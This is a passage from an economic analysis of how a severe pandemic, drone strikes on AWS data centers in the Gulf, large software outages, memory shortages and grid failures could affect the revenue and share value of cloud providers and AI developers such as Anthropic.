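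The loss was small partly because most people kept going to work. Many cities closed theaters, bars and schools, typically for about four weeks, but none closed all non-essential businesses. Bodenhorn (2020), in *Business in a Time of Spanish Influenza*, attributes this partly to the Wilson administration's reluctance to disrupt the war effort. Sickness still forced some firms to close and left others shorthanded.

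Estimates by Barro and colleagues imply that the 1918 flu cost the United States only about 1.5% of its output. The country lost nearly 4% during COVID-19, a less deadly disease. If Americans responded to a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu the way they did to COVID-19, the economic loss could be much larger than the 1918 estimates suggest.

### Why the war makes share prices hard to read

American flu deaths peaked in October 1918, and World War I ended on November 11. Peace was good news for most shareholders but bad news for companies with military orders. Annual stock returns combine these effects of peace with the effect of the epidemic.

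Barro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the flu and the war by accounting for each country's combat deaths. They estimated that, at the average combat death rate, the war lowered stock returns by 19 points. But they found yearly combat deaths for only seven countries, and for the others they assumed that deaths followed the same timing as in an allied or enemy country. Since the flu and the war both killed many people in 1918, an error in measuring deaths from one can easily change the estimated effect of the other.

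Del Angel, Fohlin and Weidenmier (2021), in *Do Global Pandemics Matter for Stock Prices?*, built a weekly index of New York shares and used New York Times reports to account for war news. Share prices tended to be low when the death rate was high (a correlation of −0.73). The death rate explained up to 24% of the index movements that their model could not predict from the past.

But Velde writes that financial markets "sailed through the episode with nonchalance". Both accounts could be right, because share prices can follow the death rate closely without falling very far.

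### Deaths among working-age adults

Influenza usually kills mainly the very young and the old. In 1918 it also killed many healthy adults in their twenties and thirties. Velde estimates that the United States had about 300,000 more deaths than usual from influenza and pneumonia among people aged 20 to 60 that year, equal to 0.8% of the labor force. By comparison, the First World War killed 116,000 American soldiers.

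COVID-19 killed mostly older people, many of whom had retired. An engineered disease might also kill many younger people, on whom AI firms depend heavily. Deaths among working-age people do more economic damage because companies lose workers whose skills took years to learn. Even if a developer's own staff stayed safe, as this analysis assumes, the disease could kill its customers' programmers and the technicians who repair its suppliers' machines.

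### What economic models predict

The avian flu outbreaks of the early 2000s led several governments and economists to model a repeat of the 1918 flu pandemic. McKibbin and Sidorenko (2006), in *Global Macroeconomic Consequences of Pandemic Influenza*, estimated that a pandemic would cost the world between $330 billion and $4.4 trillion. They assumed that it would reduce the number of workers, raise business costs, turn consumers away from some industries, and change how investors rated the risk of each country. The table gives their estimated loss of output in the first year for the United States and for two countries that AI chip supplies depend on.

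| Scenario | Deaths worldwide | United States | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1.4 million | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Moderate | 14 million | 1.4% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Severe | 71 million | 3.0% | 7.1% | 7.8% |
| Ultra | 142 million | 5.5% | 13.8% | 15.1% |

In these scenarios share prices fall, bond prices rise, and investors move money to North America and Europe.

The Congressional Budget Office's *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2005, revised July 2006) covers only the United States. In its severe scenario, 90 million people fall ill, more than two million die, and output is about 4.25% lower over the following year, roughly the loss in a typical postwar recession. A little over half of the loss comes from missing workers. The office assumed that 30% of workers in most industries would fall ill, that 2.5% of those would die, and that the survivors would miss three weeks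 of work because they were sick, afraid or looking after someone. The remaining loss comes from people avoiding places such as restaurants and hotels. The office called this estimate "extremely rough" and based it loosely on Hong Kong's experience with SARS in 2003.

Other forecasts differed widely. The Congressional Budget Office's updated *A Potential Influenza Pandemic* (2006) cites a Canadian study that put the loss from a 1918-style pandemic at only 0.3% to 1.1% of output. An Australian study estimated nearly 6%, even though it assumed only about a third of 1918's deaths. Assumptions about how people would react can therefore affect a forecast as much as the assumed number of deaths.

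A more recent scenario is more severe than the 1918 pandemic. The London insurance market Lloyd's (2024) and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated losses of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion over five years. The highest figure is 6.4% of the world's output over that period, or about a third of one year's output. That figure is for a disease that kills more than 5% of those infected, and *Human pandemic*, the summary by Lloyd's, lists no historical precedent for such a disease. In that scenario, the world economy struggles to recover within the five years. Lloyd's puts the average loss across its three scenarios at $13.6 trillion and the expected loss at $396 billion, which implies about a 3% chance of such an event in five years.

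Even a five-year slump would not ruin shareholders by itself. If the profits of the hypothetical $200 billion company from the first section were 30% lower than expected for five years and then returned to the expected path, its value would fall by only about 6%.

### When essential workers stay home

An AI developer can gain from a mild pandemic, but the deadlier the disease, the more of the people who keep the developer's data centers running fall ill or refuse to come in. The developer's shares could then fall instead of rise.

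Illness alone may keep few workers away at a time. In Australia, flu incapacitated only 2% of the labor force at its peak in 1919, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Economic Effects of the Spanish Flu* (2020). The Congressional Budget Office assumed three missed weeks of work, including time missed because of fear or caring for others. If 30% of workers missed that much, about 7% would be absent on average during a three-month wave [0.3 × 3 ÷ 13]. Absences would be uneven, and in 2006 the American government advised employers to plan for up to 40% of staff being away in the worst two weeks.

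Some essential industries ran short of workers in 1918. Velde quotes reports to the Federal Reserve that Pennsylvania's mines were producing 250,000 to 300,000 fewer tons of anthracite coal a week and that some had closed. Around Kansas City, many miners were away for one to two weeks and were too weak to do their old jobs when they returned. But the shortage of miners was brief, and Velde found that it did not spread to the rest of the economy.

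It is harder to predict how many healthy people would refuse to work. In surveys before COVID-19, the share of health workers who said they would stay away in a flu pandemic ranged from less than a tenth to more than half. Most health workers did come to work in 2020, when the risk to a healthy adult of working age was low. Liberia's 2014 Ebola epidemic killed about 8% of the country's doctors, nurses and midwives, and many clinics closed because staff had died or fled.

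Higher pay would persuade some people to come in. If working at a data center added a 30% chance of catching a disease that kills a tenth of those infected, it would add a 3% risk of death. At the government's usual $10 million per life, compensating each worker for that risk would take $300,000. For 150 workers, that comes to $45 million, or about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue for one day in the third quarter of 2026. A developer could easily afford this, and probably several times as much. But the $10 million figure comes from how people treat much smaller risks, and some workers would refuse any amount if they might infect their children.

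Another solution is to house staff where they work. When New York's grid operator did this in 2020, it needed only a few dozen volunteers, who lived in trailers beside the control rooms. This works best for small teams that isolate themselves before anyone is infected. It is much less practical for crews who repair power lines or drivers who deliver fuel. Nuclear plants also stop to refuel every 18 to 24 months, and each stop can bring in a thousand or more contractors.

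If power plants lost too many workers, the developer and its customers would lose power together, much as in an attack on the grid.

### How long AI computers can run without repairs

Data centers employ few people relative to their revenue. A large one may have only one or two hundred staff, with far fewer on site at any one time. Engineers elsewhere can control the software and move work away from a broken machine, but someone has to be there to replace a part.

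Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how quickly AI computers deteriorate. In 2024 the company reported that faults in chips and their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days while it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. At that rate there would be about 670 in six months. Without repairs, the data center would lose about 4% of its capacity if each fault permanently disabled one chip, or about 28% if each permanently disabled a whole server of eight chips. The true figure could be lower, because many faults disappear after a restart.

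A data center with steady power could probably lose most of its repair staff for several months and still serve customers. Cooling failures are more urgent because chips overheat within minutes if the pumps stop, so a site needs at least a few qualified people who can reach it immediately.

### New chips and new buildings

AI firms would probably run short of new equipment before they lost many of their existing machines. In McKibbin and Sidorenko's ultra scenario, Taiwan and South Korea lose a share of output about two and a half times as large as the United States does. South Korea makes most of the memory used with Taiwan's AI processors.

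Those estimates rely on measures of health care and geography that are now two decades old, and Taiwan controlled COVID-19 far better than the United States did in 2020. But even a limited outbreak can disrupt chip production. In June 2021, King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company that tests chips, expected its output that month to fall by about a third because of infections among its workers, even though COVID-19 was unlikely to kill people of their age.

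Construction may stop before existing operations do. During the Ebola epidemic in Liberia, the steel company ArcelorMittal kept its iron ore mine open, but contractors building an expansion invoked an emergency clause and sent their staff home. If this happened to AI firms, they could keep most of their current revenue and still disappoint investors.

### Which customers would keep paying

Under the Congressional Budget Office's assumptions, hotels, restaurants and entertainment companies would lose the most business and health care would gain. Banks, insurers and software companies could operate largely from home, although some of their customers would be in financial trouble.

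Suppose the invented developer from the section on company filings gets 20 of its 100 in revenue from the worst-hit industries, which cut their spending by 80%. Another 60 comes from businesses that cut theirs by 20%, and the last 20 comes from hospitals, drug companies and others that spend 50% more. Revenue would fall to 82, and with costs still at 90, the developer would lose 8 instead of making 10. If the last group doubled its spending instead, revenue would be 92 and the developer would make 2.

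The outcome therefore depends heavily on a group of customers whose needs are hard to predict, and also on how long the others can keep paying. A software company with enough cash for a year might keep all its AI subscriptions through the first wave of disease but cancel them in the third.

### Whether investors would cover the losses

American developers would have an advantage if investors moved money to the United States, as McKibbin and Sidorenko expect, although frightened investors mostly want safe bonds, not shares in companies that lose money. *The economic impact*, also by Lloyd's, warns that uncertainty could lead companies to hold back large investments. For AI firms, this might mean that cloud providers postpone new data centers even if demand for computing is still rising.

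Anthropic would have time to wait before raising money. By the earlier estimate, its cash would last about two years even if its revenue halved and its costs doubled. A developer with heavy losses and less cash might have to sell new shares during the pandemic.

Central banks might also be less able to help than in 2020. If consumer prices rose along with deaths, as they did in the 1918 pandemic, higher interest rates could reduce the value of AI shares even as customers used the models more.

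### Could demand for AI rise enough to offset the damage?

A severe pandemic would create urgent work for AI in medicine. Axios reports that some developers hope the technology that could help someone create a pathogen will also help others prevent it or protect people against it. Governments would probably pay almost any price to get a vaccine months sooner.

AI firms might still not earn enough to offset losses elsewhere. In 2020 Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators didn't authorize it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. AI can help with both, but it can't make volunteers' immune systems respond faster or eliminate the time it takes to build a factory.

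The American government's main COVID-19 vaccine program cost about $18 billion. If a similar program spent a tenth of its budget on Anthropic's models, that $1.8 billion would be less than 3% of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue. A deadlier disease would justify a much larger program, but a government might also order AI developers to reserve computing for vaccine research at a price it set.

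AI firms could earn more by replacing absent workers. The Congressional Budget Office's severe scenario implies that missing workers would cost the United States about 2.25% of its output, or roughly $700 billion today. If AI systems could do a tenth of that work and their developers kept a fifth of its value, the developers would earn about $14 billion. However, many of the absent workers would be drivers, nurses and technicians, whose work a language model can't do, and many office workers would still be working from home.

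Shareholders would gain most if the change lasted. A company that automated its accounts department because half its accountants were ill might never go back. For the hypothetical $200 billion company, a permanent rise in growth from 5% to 6% would increase its value by 25%, four times what it would lose in the five-year slump described above. An AI developer could therefore be worth more after a severe pandemic than before it, even after two or three terrible years.

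For that to happen, the developer would need working data centers, enough chips to serve the new customers, and enough cash to survive until those customers paid. This is plausible in a pandemic like that of 1918. It is much less likely if the disease keeps essential workers off the job for months, because the developer would then have to turn customers away when they most needed its services.

### Where the models stop being reliable

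Most of these forecasts start from the 1918 flu pandemic. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that 2.5% of infected people would die, and Britain's Cabinet Office uses the same figure in its reasonable worst case. In an earlier report, Lloyd's warned planners not to rely too heavily on 1918, since other diseases can kill a larger share of the people they infect. Of the 112 people known to have caught avian flu between January 2004 and August 2005, 57 died, although doctors probably missed many milder cases. In its update, the Congressional Budget Office notes that some medical experts thought the worst case could be much worse than its severe scenario, especially if the virus began to spread easily among people without becoming less deadly.

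The models also leave out the kind of breakdown that would hurt AI firms most. McKibbin and Sidorenko's published assumptions don't include a power failure once too many operators are absent. Between their severe and ultra scenarios, the number of deaths doubles and most countries' losses roughly double. Such a model would be expected to show losses rising steadily, so this result is poor evidence that a real economy would keep functioning.

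Engineered pathogens add other uncertainties. Axios describes one that could spread before health systems recognized it and resist existing treatments. Someone who released it once could do so again, perhaps with a version that evaded the first vaccine. Jones mentions a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox to illustrate the danger. The comparison can't be literally true, because smallpox killed about three in ten of those it infected, and he doesn't estimate what such a virus would do to companies or share prices.

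He cites an earlier estimate, made with two colleagues, that society would give up 28% of a year's output to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of people. If people value their lives that highly, they might stay home for much longer than three weeks when a disease is several times deadlier. But the death rate at which essential services would begin to fail also depends on protective equipment, how soon a vaccine arrives, and whether workers trust their employers, so two diseases with the same death rate could have very different effects on the same data center.

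For a pandemic like that of 1918, L could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to more than 50%. In a much deadlier one, L could approach 100%, because the developer might lose its power supply, customers and funding at the same time. There might also be no market price to measure the loss. The New York Stock Exchange closed for more than four months when the First World War began in 1914, and an employee whose lock-up ended during such a closure would have nowhere to sell their shares.

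## What outages, strikes and chip shortages have cost cloud and AI firms

In a pandemic, data centers lose workers but keep their buildings and machines. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, and AWS has since reported its fastest growth in nearly five years.

### The strikes on AWS in the Gulf

On March 1, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The strikes were part of Iran's retaliation for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged the structures and cut off power, and that water from firefighting did further harm. Around 60 AWS services in the area failed on the first day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard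 claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

AWS had planned for the loss of a data center. It divides its network into 39 regions, each with at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centers built to keep working when other zones in the region fail. If one data center fails, others in its zone take over. If a whole zone fails, customers who keep copies of their software and data in a second zone can carry on there. The zones in a region are far enough apart that a fire or flood is unlikely to reach two of them, but they are within 100 kilometers of each other.

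Drones can easily cover the distance between zones, and an attacker can hit several at once. Two of the three UAE zones had problems on the first day. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites simultaneously. In Bahrain, a second zone went down in April and took the whole region offline.

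AWS's recovery forecasts got steadily worse. In early March, it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April, it expected to need several more months. On September 15, it announced that it could not restore any data customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

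Most customers had moved to other regions by September, using backups or data they could still reach. Some lost data permanently because their only copy was in an affected location.

### What the strikes cost Amazon

Amazon's first-quarter report to regulators, *Form 10-Q* (2026), includes the charges for the damaged data centers in a $447 million expense that also covers other write-downs. The total expense was less than 2% of Amazon's operating profit that quarter. AWS added $41.5 billion of property and equipment in the same quarter, about 93 times the expense.

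Amazon also gave up an estimated $150 million in revenue by waiving a full month of charges in the two regions, a move that Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) calls highly unusual. Billing was still suspended at the end of April, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). At that rate, a year without billing would cost $1.8 billion, or about 1% of AWS's annual sales. The true loss is probably smaller, because customers who moved to other AWS regions pay for what they use there.

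The effect on AWS's growth is hard to see:

| Quarter | AWS sales | Growth over a year | Disruption during the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20% | None of this size |
| Fourth, 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | Software outage in October |
| First, 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | Drone strikes in March |
| Second, 2026 | $42.2 billion | 37% | Bahrain offline, UAE badly damaged |
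| Third, 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39% | AWS gives up on restoring some data |

Even if AWS had collected another $450 million in the second quarter, its growth would have been only about 38% instead of 37%.

The cost was also tiny compared with Amazon's value. At its late October 2025 share price of $244, the company was worth about $2.6 trillion. The $447 million expense plus a year of waived charges comes to about $2.2 billion, less than 0.1% of that value. Shares often move by more than this in an hour. Any fall in Amazon's share price in early March would be weak evidence about the data centers, because a war had just begun and investors were reassessing the whole economy.

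L was therefore below 0.1% for Amazon's shareholders. A safeguard that cut the value of their shares by 0.2% would lose them money even if it were certain to prevent such an attack.

Investors have reacted far more strongly to Amazon's spending. Its shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published its third-quarter results in October 2026, despite rapid growth at AWS. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, attributes the fall to concern about Amazon's core operations and how much cash it was using to build AI data centers. With the company valued at $2.6 trillion, a 7% fall is about $180 billion, roughly 80 times the generous estimate of what the strikes cost.

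Some costs may take longer to appear. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) reports that another operator, Pure Data Centre Group, paused planned investment in the Gulf. Companies that do build there will probably pay more for insurance and protection. A cloud provider may also have to keep paying for electricity that a wrecked data center can't use. Some of Amazon's power contracts last 20 years, and it may owe money if it uses less power than agreed.

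### Software failures that left the machines intact

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and about ten days passed before 99% of the affected computers were working again. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost a total of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at $500 million.

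CrowdStrike's own costs were much smaller. In the next six months it spent or gave up roughly $100 million, partly by offering customers free products and longer subscriptions. Its shares fell 11% on the day of the outage and 36% over two weeks, while the Nasdaq fell about 6%. The drop cut the company's value by some $30 billion, several times the estimated loss to its customers. By late November the shares were above their pre-outage price.

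AWS's outage of October 20, 2025 began with a fault in the system that tells software where to find one of AWS's main databases. The fault spread to other services in AWS's largest region, in Virginia, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. Parametrix estimated American companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million. Amazon's shares rose 1.6% on the day of the outage. Eleven days later they rose another 9.6% after the company reported strong results, according to Context.ph's *AI powers Amazon profit growth*. AWS grew at its fastest rate in 13 quarters during the quarter of the outage, as Amazon (2026) announced in February.

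Thirteen months later, Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and the Teams meeting software, failed around the world. In its *Post Incident Report* (2026), Microsoft blames a hidden Windows defect that emerged under heavy traffic during maintenance. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in an important gateway had stopped responding. Microsoft's preliminary estimate of the disruption's length was 23 hours and 50 minutes. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) cites the analytics firm CyberCube's figures of about 18 hours of severe disruption and 38 hours in total.

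Microsoft's shares fell just over 3% at one point, according to the German market report *Outlook offline* (2026). For a company worth trillions of dollars, that is a loss in market value far larger than anyone's estimate of the damage. Investors may have worried about losing customers, or overreacted.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 | Microsoft 365, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
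| Duration | 80 minutes to withdraw the update, about 10 days for most repairs | About 15 hours | 24 to 38 hours |
| Estimated losses | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies | $500 million to $650 million for American companies | $100 million to $1 billion for insurers |
| Supplier's own cost | About $100 million over six months | Credits to customers who claimed them | Credits of up to a month's fee to customers who claim them |
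| Share price | Down 11% on the day and 36% after two weeks | Up 1.6% on the day | Down just over 3% at one point |

The Microsoft failure was the first in a series of outages between November 12 and 17, 2026. On the second day, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped flights from taking off across the United States for more than four hours. Airlines canceled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the fault, according to EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). Problems at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency followed. Americans sent 6.4 million outage reports to the website Downdetector in a week, but the site's research chief considered the cluster partly a coincidence and saw a falling trend, according to Gioino's *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026).

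Officials found no evidence of an attack or of a link between the failures. AI may have contributed indirectly. Organizations are hurrying to fix flaws that AI tools have found in widely used software, and the fixes can themselves cause failures, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on such a fix. Investors still bought Anthropic shares when the company listed two days after the last of these outages.

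CrowdStrike's shares fell much further than Amazon's or Microsoft's, probably because it sells mainly one kind of product, meant to protect computers. A frontier developer is more like CrowdStrike because it also depends on one main business. But most of CrowdStrike's fall came from the fear that customers would blame it and leave. A developer would have less reason to expect such a fall if an attack shut down its data centers and nobody blamed its models.

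Staff with shares in a company that suffered an outage could lose a lot if they had to sell before the price recovered. A CrowdStrike employee whose shares were worth $1 million before its outage would have received about $640,000 by selling two weeks afterward, but would have lost nothing by waiting four months.

### Why customers bear most of the loss

A supplier usually compensates customers for an outage with a service credit, which reduces a later bill. Microsoft credits email customers 25% of a month's fee if the service was available for less than 99.9% of the month, 50% if it was below 99%, and 100% if it was below 95%. A customer who had no email for 23 hours and 50 minutes in November had service for 96.7% of the month, so the credit would be half the month's fee. CyberCube counted 38 hours, which would put availability at 94.7%, and the customer could claim the whole fee.

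Sunny K S (2026) points out in *Microsoft 365 Was Down for Hours* that a customer's real loss from an outage may be far larger than the credit it receives. For example, suppose a firm pays $12 a month for each of its ten employees. A 50% credit is worth $60, but if each employee lost four hours of work worth $40 an hour, the firm lost $1,600.

Many customers don't get even that. Microsoft pays only those who apply by the end of the following month with the right evidence, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 went down?* (2026). A small business may get only a few dollars, hardly worth an hour of paperwork. Requiring customers to apply saves Microsoft a lot of money, since it would lose about 4% of its yearly revenue from the service if every customer claimed half a month's fee.

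Standard contracts also limit what customers can recover in court. AWS's usual agreement excludes lost profits and caps damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. When Delta demanded compensation for its $500 million loss, CrowdStrike replied that their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. Delta sued anyway, and a judge allowed much of the case to proceed. Cloud contracts generally excuse failures caused by events outside the provider's control, such as war, so AWS may have owed its Gulf customers nothing when it waived their bills.

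Insurance covers only part of the difference. Policies often pay only after an outage has lasted 8 to 12 hours. Payment also depends on whether the policy covers accidental failures as well as attacks (Recamara, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*). Estimates of insured losses from the Microsoft outage ranged up to $1 billion. Even this was well below the point at which investors would lose money on cyber catastrophe bonds, which cover only exceptionally large insurance losses (Willard, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*).

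Angry customers need a long time to move to another cloud provider because they have to copy their data, rewrite software that relies on the old provider's tools, and retrain staff. Many have also signed long contracts. At the end of March 2026, Amazon's customers had committed to about $364 billion of future purchases, mostly from AWS, and the contracts had an average of 5.5 years left.

After the strikes, AWS advised its Gulf customers to move to its other regions, so Amazon could keep their business despite losing the data centers they had used. CrowdStrike's customers mostly stayed after its faulty update, and in the first full quarter afterward the company kept about 97% of its subscription revenue, before counting new sales.

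### AI developers that use several clouds

A frontier developer buys computing from cloud providers and sells to other businesses. If its provider fails, the developer may receive a credit on its computing bill, but it loses the revenue it would have earned from its own customers.

Renting from several providers reduces this risk. Anthropic's Claude models reportedly kept working through the AWS outage of October 2025 because Anthropic could also run them on other companies' machines. How well this works depends on how much spare capacity the developer has.

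Suppose a developer gets 40% of its computing capacity from one provider and 30% from each of two others, and normally uses 85% of the total. If the largest provider fails, the developer still has 60% of its capacity and can serve about 71% of normal demand [60 ÷ 85]. If it normally used all its capacity, it could serve only 60%.

A company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would lose about $54 million a day if its sales fell by 29%. Six months of this would cost roughly $10 billion, or 0.9% of the $1.1 trillion at which investors valued Anthropic when it listed. Shareholders would lose much more if customers who left during those months didn't come back.

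Customers can often switch AI models more easily than clouds. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors, reports that chief executive Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years. He thinks most companies will use several of them, sometimes within the same application. A customer whose software can already use two models could move all its work to the second within minutes of the first failing. An outage therefore threatens AWS less than it threatens a model developer, whose customers may already have accounts with rivals.

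Using several clouds also doesn't protect a developer from flaws those clouds share. The providers buy chips from many of the same factories and run some of the same software. In November 2026, the American cybersecurity agency urged organizations to install an emergency fix for Java, a programming language many large companies depend on. An attacker who found such a flaw first could shut down services at several clouds on the same day.

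AI products can fail even when the model is working. During the Microsoft outage, the company's assistant, Copilot, lost access to the emails, calendars and files that make it useful at work. A developer whose models are built into other companies' software could lose usage in the same way, even if it rents computing from several cloud providers.

### When chips and memory run short

The chip shortage that followed the first months of COVID-19 hurt some buyers much more than others. Carmakers canceled orders in early 2020 because they expected to sell fewer cars. Chipmakers gave that capacity to computer and phone makers, whose sales were rising. When demand for cars recovered sooner than expected, the carmakers had to wait for chips. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage would cost them $210 billion in sales in 2021. That year, sales grew 37% at AWS and about 25% at TSMC,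 the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

The shortage in 2026 is in memory chips. AI data centers have bought so much memory that its price has risen for everyone, including the companies that build the data centers. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy told investors in July that Amazon would spend $220 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 instead of $200 billion because memory had become more expensive. If higher prices account for the whole increase, Amazon is paying 10% more for the same equipment and buildings. The extra $20 billion is about nine times the generous estimate of what the drone strikes cost Amazon.

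AWS has become more profitable despite higher equipment costs. Its operating profit rose 55% to $17.77 billion in the third quarter (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026). That was 39% of its sales, up from 35% a year earlier. This is partly because companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If the machines last five years, the extra $20 billion reduces profit by only about $4 billion a year.

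Scarcity also raises the value of machines that a cloud provider already owns. In January 2026, AWS raised the price of reserving some servers with Nvidia's H200 chips by about 15%, although the chips had been on the market for more than a year. For example, a provider might rent out servers for $100 million a year and spend $40 million running them. If it can charge 15% more, its yearly profit rises from $60 million to $75 million, a gain of 25%, without new investment.

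The gain has limits. Customers with long contracts may have fixed prices, so a provider can charge more only for new agreements. Chips also go out of date. Amazon shortened the expected lives of some of its servers because AI technology was changing fast, which added $1.4 billion to its costs in 2025, according to its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. If an attack or a pandemic stopped factories from making better chips, though, the old ones would stay competitive for longer.

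A shortage raises costs for developers that rent their machines whenever they need more computing than they have reserved. Anthropic's short-term purchases, for example, helped turn its third-quarter profit into a loss. A long contract at a fixed price protects a developer from higher prices as long as the supplier delivers, though the same commitment could ruin the developer in a slump.

The Iran war threatened chip supplies as well as data centers. Before the war, Qatar produced around 30% of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, and shipped it through the Strait of Hormuz. But memory prices were already rising steeply in late 2025, so the war cannot have started the memory shortage. The war affected Amazon's costs more directly through fuel. VectorShift's (2026) automated summary of Amazon's July investor call lists higher transport costs from fuel prices linked to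 the conflict.

### How a larger attack would differ

The Gulf regions brought in only about 1% of AWS's sales, if the estimate of $150 million a month is right, and their customers could move to regions the war hadn't reached. An attack on a much larger share of AWS's data centers would leave many customers with nowhere to move. Jassy expects demand to exceed AWS's capacity in 2026 and 2027 even without an attack. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, says in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realize how scarce computing for AI already is.

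At the end of March, AWS's property and equipment had a book value of $223 billion. If an attack destroyed 30% of it, Amazon would write off about $67 billion, or 2.6% of its market value at the October 2025 share price. Most of the harm to shareholders would come from lost sales and the fear of more attacks.

Amazon could replace destroyed chips fairly quickly if it could still buy them. It told investors in October that it installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day. At that rate, replacing half a million chips would take 81 days. But the chips would need a building with power and cooling, and providing one takes much longer. Nine months after the first strikes, AWS has not fully restored either Gulf region.

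The software failures were short because engineers could find the fault and reverse it, and nobody was trying to stop them. Attackers could erase backups, disable repair tools, and strike again as soon as services returned. Investors regained confidence in CrowdStrike partly because the failure didn't happen again. They would have less reason to forgive a company that repeatedly went offline, even if the attacks weren't its fault.

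Customers also stayed in business through all these failures, apart from a few hours or days of disruption. Most of those in the Gulf could pay for computing elsewhere, and companies that lost email for a day still needed it afterwards. If an attack stopped customers' own businesses for months, many would need less computing and might be unable to pay for what they had already ordered.

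## What a long attack on the power grid would do to data centers

When the grid fails, batteries take over within a fraction of a second and keep a data center running for minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Some sites have large battery banks, some put a small battery in every rack of servers, and some use a heavy spinning flywheel to supply power until the generator starts, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the grid.

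Once a data center switches to its generators, how long it can keep running depends on fuel. Standby generators can typically run for 24 to 48 hours, according to the business news site BeBeez. Some sites that only train AI models have less backup power, because a developer can pause training and resume later from a saved copy, while paying customers won't wait out a long outage for an answer.

### Twenty tankers a day

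A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons for each kilowatt-hour. The supplier Diesel Service & Supply, for example, lists 141.9 gallons an hour for a 2,000-kilowatt machine at full load, or 0.071 gallons per kilowatt-hour. A data center that draws 100 megawatts, including cooling, therefore needs

100,000 kilowatts × 24 hours × 0.07 gallons = 168,000 gallons a day

An American tanker truck carries roughly 8,500 gallons, so the site needs about 20 deliveries a day. A one-gigawatt site needs 1.68 million gallons a day, which takes about 200 deliveries, or one every seven minutes. A two-day supply would be 3.4 million gallons.

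At $5 a gallon, fuel for the one-gigawatt site would cost $8.4 million a day. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $185 million a day, so it could pay for fuel at several such sites. Getting the fuel delivered would be much harder. *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026) reports that PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., already supplies about 11 gigawatts to data centers. If those data centers all switched to diesel, they would burn more than 18 million gallons a day, over a tenth of the diesel and heating oil the United States normally uses.

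Fuel deliveries also depend on electricity. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, tanker trucks couldn't refill because filling stations stopped working and traffic jams blocked the roads, according to Beck Peccoz's *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* reports that one telecom company had to ask Portugal's civil protection authorities for help refueling its generators.

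An operator can make the fuel last longer by stopping training and serving only paying customers. If that halves the site's power use, a two-day supply of fuel lasts four days. But after a week or two of continuous running, the generators need oil changes and start to break down, because manufacturers design most standby engines for occasional use.

### Power plants on the site

Some developers are building their own gas-fired plants. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on-site generation is changing from a backup into a permanent supply. A data center company and Google are developing a Texas site that will have 933 megawatts of gas turbines not connected to the public grid (White & Case, *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, 2026).

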